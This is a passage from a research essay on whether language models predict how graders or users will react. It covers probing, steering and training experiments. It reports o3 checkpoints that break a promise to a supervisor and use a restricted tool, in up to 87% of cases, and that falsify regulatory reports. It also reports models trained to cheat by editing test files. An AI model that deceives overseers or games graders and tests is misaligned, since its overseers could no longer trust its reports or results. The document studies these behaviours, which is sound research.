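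They applied the method to four checkpoints saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other.

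In another experiment, the conflict was between honesty and finishing a task. The model could complete a coding task only with a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it. It broke that promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
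| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before training on the documents. Teaching it that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed its behaviour little, while teaching it the opposite nearly eliminated the broken promises. This resembles a rat that stops pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty generally more prominent, but both versions discuss honesty, so that can't explain the difference between them. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

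### Checks on the measurement

Since nobody knows in advance whom o3 tries to please, the researchers also tested the method on models where the answer was known. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please in every pairing. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points on comprehensions. But on the three other evaluations, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's lean towards the grader. The method is therefore least well validated for users, the readers who matter most in ordinary chat.

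Two models trained by another organisation, Redwood Research, provided a more independent check. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, they had learned to cheat by changing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions was 86 points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In its version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't make a model adopt the grader's preferred way of building lists, so the models seem to have learned something more general.

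o3's gap might have grown simply because later checkpoints were better at recalling the documents. Among the longest fifth of reasoning traces on ten of the evaluations, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%. The gap still grew when the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled an authority's preference and confused none. However, that filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten evaluations, so the comparison depends on a small and unusual sample. The gap also grew when the researchers compared reasoning of equal length and when they used plain percentages instead of log-odds. All the checkpoints could state the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked.

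Later checkpoints might also find it more believable that a grader cares about quotation marks than that a chief executive does. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did for all four authorities, which is weak evidence against this. Højmark and colleagues have not yet compared the grader with an authority more closely tied to code, such as Python's official style guide. The o3 results also come from a single training run. The researchers had to revise the documents and training procedure extensively before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean that training hadn't instilled the belief.

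### Following a preference and predicting a reaction

These results are strong evidence against a fixed habit in the late o3 checkpoint. The model's beliefs about the grader affect what it writes. Past reward for one coding style can't explain why two copies of the same model write in opposite styles, each matching a preference it has only read about.

Even so, the model may not be predicting a reaction to each answer. It could follow a rule about the grader's taste, such as "The grader likes single quotes, so use single quotes", without estimating how any particular answer will score. A model following such a rule would pass the devaluation test, because its behaviour would change as soon as the preference did. The test therefore shows that the grader's preferences influence π in the formula above, but not that they do so through a forecast *A*(*c*, *r*).

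One transcript does contain such a forecast. After training on documents in which the grader wants the task finished, the late checkpoint considered sending an honest message that it couldn't complete the task. In its reasoning it wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?", and concluded that the unit tests would fail. It then promised not to use the restricted tool and used it. The model predicted a reader's verdict on one possible reply and gave that verdict as a reason for writing another. But the researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, and written reasoning doesn't always match what determines the action. The forecast was also written out, so the transcript doesn't show that a model makes such forecasts in its activations alone.

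The results about graders also do not transfer directly to users. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model may rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. A model could then flatter the cryptocurrency user out of habit, yet carefully work out what a grader wants when writing code.

### Models trained to predict the reply first

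Researchers can also build a system in which a forecast determines the wording. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write a hidden draft, predict in words how the user would reply, and revise the draft accordingly. A separate classifier reads only the predicted reply and labels it satisfied or unsatisfied. If the label is "unsatisfied", the model writes a new draft with the predicted complaint in its context. The user sees a draft only when the predicted reply is labelled "satisfied" or the model has used up its revisions. The model can also ask a question instead of drafting.

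The training is roughly the reverse of loss masking, because it rewards the model for predicting the user's words. A larger Qwen model played the user. After each conversation, the researchers also asked this simulated user how it would have replied to every draft that the model had discarded. If *d* is a draft, *u′* the simulated user's reply to it, |*u′*| the number of tokens in that reply and *S* the set of drafts, the prediction loss is

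*L*ₚᵣₑ𝒹 = −(1/|*S*|) Σ (1/|*u′*|) log *p*(*u′* | *c*, *d*)

with *c* including any earlier drafts and predictions from the same turn. The discarded drafts are valuable because they give different replies to the same user in the same conversation, which rewards the model for predicting how the reaction depends on the wording. A second loss, from reinforcement learning, rewards success at the task and slightly penalises the effort it costs the user. The researchers scale the prediction loss so that its gradient is never more than half as large as the gradient from reinforcement learning.

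The scores below are the percentage of maths problems solved, the percentage of software tests passed, and a measure of overlap between the finished document and a reference text.

| Version | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no drafting loop | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Drafting loop with prediction training | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| Drafting loop without prediction training | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
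| Drafting loop with prediction training, no effort penalty | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |
| Drafting loop with neither | 77.2 | 48.1 | 18.1 |

On maths, the loop with prediction training scored 5.5 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. Without prediction training, the loop still scored 3.7 points higher, so planning and a second attempt evidently help even when the predictions are untrained. The remaining 1.8 points are about one standard error of either score, but prediction training raised the score in all three domains, with and without the effort penalty. It also made the predictions more accurate. On coding, word overlap between predicted and actual replies was 43.8 out of 100 with prediction training and 12.8 without it.

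So a forecast can influence the wording and improve the result. In this system, though, the researchers' instructions and the classifier guarantee that influence, so the system is weak evidence about whether ordinary chat models work this way. The forecast is also written text and concerns *u′* rather than *s′*. Simulated users report problems with a draft fairly directly, but a real user might hide their disappointment behind a thank-you, and even a perfect predictor of that reply would then stop revising too early. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested the system with people.

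*Know You Before You Speak* describes a system that predicts the user's state explicitly. It plays a counsellor who tries to help a client become ready to change, and it represents the client's readiness as one of three stages. For each possible action *a*, such as a type of question or encouragement, it estimates the client's next stage and next message, then chooses the action with the lowest value of

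*G*(*a*) = E[*H*(*s′* | *u′*, *a*)] − E[log *p*ₚᵣₑ𝒻(*u′*)]

Here *H* measures the system's expected uncertainty about the client's state after the client replies, and *p*ₚᵣₑ𝒻 is high for messages the counsellor would like to hear. The system therefore favours actions that reveal something about the client or lead to promising replies. With Qwen3-8B, 75.9% of simulated clients reached the stage of preparing for change, compared with 62.1% without this way of choosing actions.

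Separately prompted language-model modules estimate the stages and predict the transitions, so the forecast in this system is again outside the activations. The system predicted the client's next stage correctly 71.7% of the time, though some of that accuracy could come from clients who stayed at the same stage.

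## Experiments that would separate a forecast of the reader from a forecast of the reply

Systems built to predict a reader's reaction before answering write the prediction out, so researchers can read it. Finding such a prediction inside an ordinary chat model is harder, partly because of a limit on every probe. A model computes its activations from its weights and the text it has processed. The weights are the same in every conversation, so the activations can differ between two readers only if the text does.

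### What a probe can add to the text

Let *X* be the text so far, including any developer's instructions and the part of the response already written. Let *H* be the activations computed from it, and *Y* the reader's state after the response. There are two ways to split up the information that *X* and *H* together carry about *Y*:

*I*(*Y*; *X*, *H*) = *I*(*Y*; *X*) + *I*(*Y*; *H* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *H*) + *I*(*Y*; *X* | *H*)

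Because *X* determines *H*, someone who has the text learns nothing further about the reader from the activations, and *I*(*Y*; *H* | *X*) is zero. Since *I*(*Y*; *X* | *H*) can't be negative, it follows that

*I*(*Y*; *H*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

If nothing the cryptocurrency user has written hints at how they will take a warning, the model's activations can't contain a hint either. A probe can only show that the model has made information in the text easy to extract. That can still be worth knowing, because the model may have applied knowledge about people that a simple classifier lacks. But an ideal reader of the text would predict the reaction at least as well as any probe, so a probe that beats a text-only baseline shows only that the baseline missed something in the text.

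How much a probe improves on other predictors depends on which predictors it is compared with. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a small model would answer logic puzzles correctly, using activations from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens and 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies. But a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the text of those 48 tokens reached 0.770. On a second set of puzzles, confidence combined with simple features of the question, such as its length and number of proof steps, did about as well as the probe (0.681 and 0.683).

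Kirin then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant just as giving one user two responses holds mood constant. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. Scoring by word frequencies did so in 75%, so the text still accounted for the result. Both methods mostly identified wrong answers that the model would reach early.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that activations added little on one task, where a baseline built from several features of the model's output already did well, but still helped on multiple-choice questions. The paper recommends reporting the scores of the baseline, the probe, and the two combined, along with the gain from adding the activations. Leaving useful signals out of the baseline can make that gain look larger while making the combined predictor worse. For reader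 reactions, a good baseline would include a language model fine-tuned on the same text and the probed model's own written prediction of how the user will react.

In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model fitted to a language model's activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text output did, especially for less common statistics. A language model might similarly represent a user's reaction even if it describes that reaction poorly.

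Some properties are also easier to find in a model's activations than others. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), using activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points, but improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points. The researchers explain that refusing is the model's own decision, so the activations must encode it, whereas correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it. By the same reasoning, the activations must encode the tone of a response but need not encode the reader's reaction, so a probe trained on reactions could easily detect tone instead.

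If a probe only matches a strong text-only baseline, the result is not evidence against a forecast, because the model and the baseline may have made the same inference. Baselines can rule out superficial cues, but they can't show which of several correlated properties a probe detects.

### Labels that mean nothing

A flexible probe may also learn the task itself rather than find the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Their real task was to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising them. The difference between its accuracy on the two tasks is its selectivity:

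| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have memorised nearly everything. Dropout, a popular way to prevent memorisation, didn't reliably help. Hewitt and Liang had more success with much smaller networks, and in some cases with less training data.

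To adapt the test to readers, researchers could randomly label each user "pleased" or "displeased" and use that label in all of the user's conversations. If a probe learned these labels as accurately as the real ones, its accuracy could come from recognising users rather than predicting their reactions. Researchers should also test probes on users and messages that did not appear in training. Kirin found that earlier results on the same model were too high, partly because examples built from the same source appeared in both the training and test data. Kirin's probes for ranking answers also scored 33% to 42% after training on shuffled labels, although chance was 28%, and the reason is unclear. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's score with its own control as well as with theoretical chance.

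*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't encode random labels. If a word always has the same random label, activations that identify the word also determine the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, which reflects both how hard the labels are to learn and the probe's final accuracy.

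### Directions that change during a conversation

Even a well-controlled probe can give the wrong reading later in a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Google's Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. The training data included a game of "opposite day", in which the user asks for wrong answers, so that the probes wouldn't merely track which answer the model was expected to give.

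They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The direction still worked on general science questions, but it reversed on questions about chakras, making false answers look more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was taking. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects, which is consistent with the representations following the role the model is playing.

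Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model before it answered, pushing its activations in a direction that normally made "yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, this push made "yes" less likely on questions about chakras. A conversation about consciousness caused no such reversal, so a direction that passes a check in one long conversation may still fail in another.

A "displeased reader" direction fitted on short chats could give reversed readings after twenty messages in which the user and the model congratulate each other about cryptocurrency. Researchers would need to recheck the direction at the same stage of the conversation, using examples with known reactions. Those examples should be on the same topic as the conversation, because the direction might still give normal readings on general ones.

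### Crossing belief with politeness

A probe that passes all these checks and predicts which users a warning will convince might still be predicting what they will write, since convinced people tend to write warmer messages. To tell the two apart, researchers need to test the probe on convinced people who write coolly and unconvinced people who write warmly.

Imagine that 400 cryptocurrency users read the same candid warning. Each privately reports whether it convinced them, much as participants in the study by Jin and colleagues privately noted their reactions, and then writes a next message that raters classify as warm or cool. A state probe detects the model's forecast of belief, and a message probe detects its forecast of the next message. Both are supposed to label readers as convinced or not. All the numbers are invented:

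| Belief after the warning | Next message | Readers in a natural sample | Readers in a balanced sample | State probe labels "convinced" | Message probe labels "convinced" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | Warm | 220 | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Convinced | Cool | 20 | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| Unconvinced | Warm | 40 | 100 | 20% | 80% |
| Unconvinced | Cool | 120 | 100 | 20% | 20% |

In the natural sample, the state probe is right for 80% of readers. The message probe is right for 176 + 4 + 8 + 96 = 284 readers, or 71%, which is better than the 60% from always guessing "convinced". In the balanced sample, the state probe stays at 80% but the message probe falls to 50%. The gap is largest among people whose messages don't match their beliefs, where the state probe is right for 80% and the message probe for 20%.

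A real probe will probably detect some of both. If *P*₁ to *P*₄ are the shares labelled "convinced" in the four rows, from top to bottom, then

belief effect = ½[(*P*₁ − *P*₃) + (*P*₂ − *P*₄)]

message effect = ½[(*P*₁ − *P*₂) + (*P*₃ − *P*₄)]

The state probe has a belief effect of 60 percentage points and a message effect of zero, and the message probe has the reverse. A probe with shares of 90%, 60%, 50% and 20% would have a belief effect of 40 points and a message effect of 30.

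The mismatched groups are useful only if the conversation contains clues to both belief and manner. For example, a user might have thanked the assistant for every suggestion and followed none of them. If a normally warm user unexpectedly writes a cold message, even an excellent predictor of messages would have expected a warm one, and the experiment would wrongly count the case against that predictor.

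On some topics, readers' replies will rarely differ from their actual reactions. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the term "reaction observability" for how far the user's next message reveals a change caused by the preceding exchange. Reaction observability is high in telecom support, where users often report directly whether an instruction worked. Financial or personal advice would probably suit this experiment better, because people have more reason to hide their reactions.

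### Changing the response, the reader and the training

Since everyone in the imagined study reads the same warning, a probe could succeed by detecting who already had doubts. The next step is to give the same readers different responses. Suppose one user has said they may need the money for an operation next year, and another has said they hate paperwork. One warning stresses that the price could collapse, and the other stresses the tax records the user would have to keep. If each user is convinced only by the warning that fits their concern, neither the user nor the warning alone predicts the outcome.

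A linear probe couldn't combine the two facts by itself. Let *a* be 1 for the user facing an operation and −1 for the user who hates paperwork, and let *v* be 1 for the warning about the price and −1 for the one about taxes. The reader is convinced when *a* and *v* match, so a linear score *ka* + *mv* + *n* would have to be positive in both matching cases and negative in both mismatched cases. The matching cases require *k* + *m* + *n* > 0 and −*k* − *m* + *n* > 0, and adding these gives *n* > 0. The mismatched cases require *k* − *m* + *n* < 0 and −*k* + *m* + *n* < 0, and adding these gives *n* < 0, which is a contradiction. If a linear probe succeeds, then, the model must already have combined information about the user with information about the warning. A probe with a hidden layer could do the combining itself.

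This experiment also needs a control, because large networks may combine many facts for no particular purpose. Researchers could pair the two users with an irrelevant property of the response, such as whether it has bullet points, and test whether a probe can decode that combination just as easily. The model might also represent only that a warning is relevant to what the user said. To separate relevance from the expected reaction, researchers could add users who react badly to the relevant argument, such as someone whose brother already lectures them about price crashes.

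An experiment can also give the same response, word for word, to readers with different private information. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) kept wording the same in this way to detect deception. A direction for what the model knows distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials, but the lies and denials answered different questions, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the questions explained the result. Pairing each user with each warning avoids this problem, because each user's disclosure then appears equally often with success and failure.

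If the private information never enters the conversation, no probe should do better than chance, and if one does, the data is flawed. Zeng and colleagues built a system in which the simulated user has requirements that the assistant can't see. They point out that the assistant could then only guess the user's reply, and that it should ask instead.

The possible explanations of a probe's success predict different results:

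| Experiment | Current reader state | Planned response | Next-turn prediction | Forecast of the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reader, different responses | No change | Same change for every reader | Change matches the expected message | Change matches the expected belief or feeling |
| Same response, readers who disclosed different facts | Same difference for any response | No difference | Difference if their messages would differ | Difference if their reactions would differ |
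| Reader known never to reply | No change | No change | Signal weakens or disappears | No change |
| Training that includes the user's words | Little change | Little change | Signal strengthens | Signal strengthens where messages reveal reactions |

To test the case where the reader never replies, the user could say that they are about to delete the app and will read the answer offline. In a control version, the user would instead promise to return, in a sentence of similar length. If the signal disappears when no reply is coming, it was probably a prediction of the next message. A signal that persists is less decisive, because a model could keep predicting messages even when none will come.

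Researchers could test the effect of loss masking by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same dialogues, with the user's words masked for only one copy. They could then repeat the comparison with dialogues in which every user politely says thank you, whether convinced or not. Training on those messages should improve predictions of thank-yous without teaching the model who was convinced. Both copies will retain what they learned from human conversations in pretraining, so small models trained from scratch would give a cleaner comparison. Researchers would have to examine activations as well as generated user turns, because Shekkizhar and colleagues found that training with masked user turns can still make a model better at writing them.

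A failed search means little unless the same method can find a forecast that is known to exist. The model that Zeng and colleagues trained to predict replies could serve as a positive control. Researchers would try to predict the simulated user's satisfaction from the model's activations at the end of a draft, before it writes the predicted reply. They would then run the same test on the version that had the same drafting loop but no prediction training. Coding looks like the best subject because the training improved predictions most there.

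If the probe found nothing in the trained model, the model might be working out its prediction only while writing it. The control would test for a forecast of messages, not of *s′*, because the system's classifier assigns labels using fixed rules based on phrases from simulated replies. A control for *s′* would need a model trained to predict what readers privately report, such as the belief ratings that participants in PersuasionTrace gave after every message.

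*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) provides another kind of control, with models trained to write the user's side of a conversation. Their text was rated nearly as natural as real users' messages, while assistants prompted to play users did worse. These models are trained to predict the user's next message but not to please anyone, so a signal that is as strong in them as in assistants could be next-turn prediction alone.

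### Steering towards displeasure

Researchers can test whether a forecast guides the wording by steering the suspected representation towards "displeased" while the model writes its response. Suppose the cryptocurrency warning has begun with "You could lose most of this money." If the model uses its forecast to choose words, steering should change what it writes next, perhaps by making it soften the next sentence or acknowledge the user's hopes. If the model only predicts the reaction, the warning should continue as before. Steering should then change only the user's next message, which researchers can check by keeping the warning fixed and having the model write the user's turn.

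However, constant steering could hide a forecast that affects the reply. If steering lowers the predicted approval *A* by the same amount δ for every response, the differences between responses stay the same, and the model writes what it would have written anyway. The same thing happens when the model predicts that a user will dislike any answer.

The steering should instead make one wording look worse than another. Researchers could show the model a blunt draft and a gentle draft, steer only while it processes the blunt one, then stop steering and ask which to send. If β is again the weight the forecast carries and π₀ the probability without it, the log-odds of choosing the blunt draft are

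log[π(blunt)/π(gentle)] = log[π₀(blunt)/π₀(gentle)] + β[*A*(blunt) − *A*(gentle)]

They should fall by βδ if the forecast guides the choice, and stay the same if β is zero.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used a similar design to study whether models act on positive and negative internal states. Seven open models wrote short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers steered each model towards a pleasant or unpleasant state while it wrote about one zone, then switched the steering off and asked it to choose a zone. More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, but it also made the passages about that zone more cheerful, which could have explained the choice.

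To separate these routes, the researchers had the model process the same passages again without steering. The words alone still influenced the choice. Stored results of computation from the original run, which the model uses at later tokens, influenced it further. In another version, the model wrote every passage without steering, and the researchers steered it only while it reread them. The text was then the same in every condition, but steering still affected the choice in five of the seven models. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects.

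If researchers compute the direction for a displeased reader from responses that annoyed people, it may encode bluntness instead. Steering with it would make the warning blunter, and the model would then sensibly predict an annoyed message from the user. Steering would seem to have changed the forecast directly, when it had only changed the tone. Having the model reread the steered warning without steering would show how much of the change in its prediction comes from the wording alone.

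Even when the text is held fixed, steering may not affect the model's view of the right person. Berg and Kaiser found that when the passages described visits by Maya instead of the model, steering still moved the model's own choice by about the same amount. It also changed predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The steering seems to have made the zone itself look good or bad to everyone. A "displeased reader" vector might likewise make a draft look bad in general, and the model would reject it without predicting anything about the user. One control would use a message to two recipients who want different things and steer towards the displeasure of only one.

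Revision alone is weak evidence too, because the model may only be recovering from the interference. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic, and the models sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of cases. Steering the model just as strongly towards an unrelated concept would show how many revisions are recoveries of this kind.

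The content of the revisions is more informative. Suppose one user dislikes hedging, another dislikes bluntness, and both receive the same moderately worded warning. If researchers steer the model towards displeasure and it uses a forecast of the reader's reaction, it should become more direct with the first user and gentler with the second. A vector that only changed tone would shift both warnings the same way, and a habit of apologising would produce the same apology for both. The revisions might also differ because the model has learned to follow a user's stated preferences more closely whenever the user seems annoyed. To test this, researchers could compare the results with steering along a direction that represents users who were annoyed before the response.

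The steering may have worked even if the generated user turn doesn't change. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added directions for pain and other emotions to models' activations and asked the models to report their state. While two of the models gave their reports, a probe could still identify the added state with 99.5% and 84.3% accuracy, but the models almost never named it. A Llama model was the one partial exception. It named the emotion in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 when it could use only the text.

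Researchers need a model that readily writes realistic user turns, and they may need to encourage it to do so. When Shekkizhar and colleagues added a question such as "What do you think?" to the end of each answer on an instruction-following benchmark, the larger gpt-oss model's rate of genuine follow-ups rose from 1.3% to 25.7%. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's user turns barely changed, so it would be a poor choice for this experiment.

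The model that Zeng and colleagues trained could also test the steering method, because a predicted complaint is known to trigger a revision in that model. Steering towards "displeased" at the end of a draft should make the model predict a complaint and then write a new draft. If it didn't, the likely problem would be the direction, layer or strength of the steering, and a similar failure in an ordinary chat model would be little evidence that it ignores its readers' reactions.
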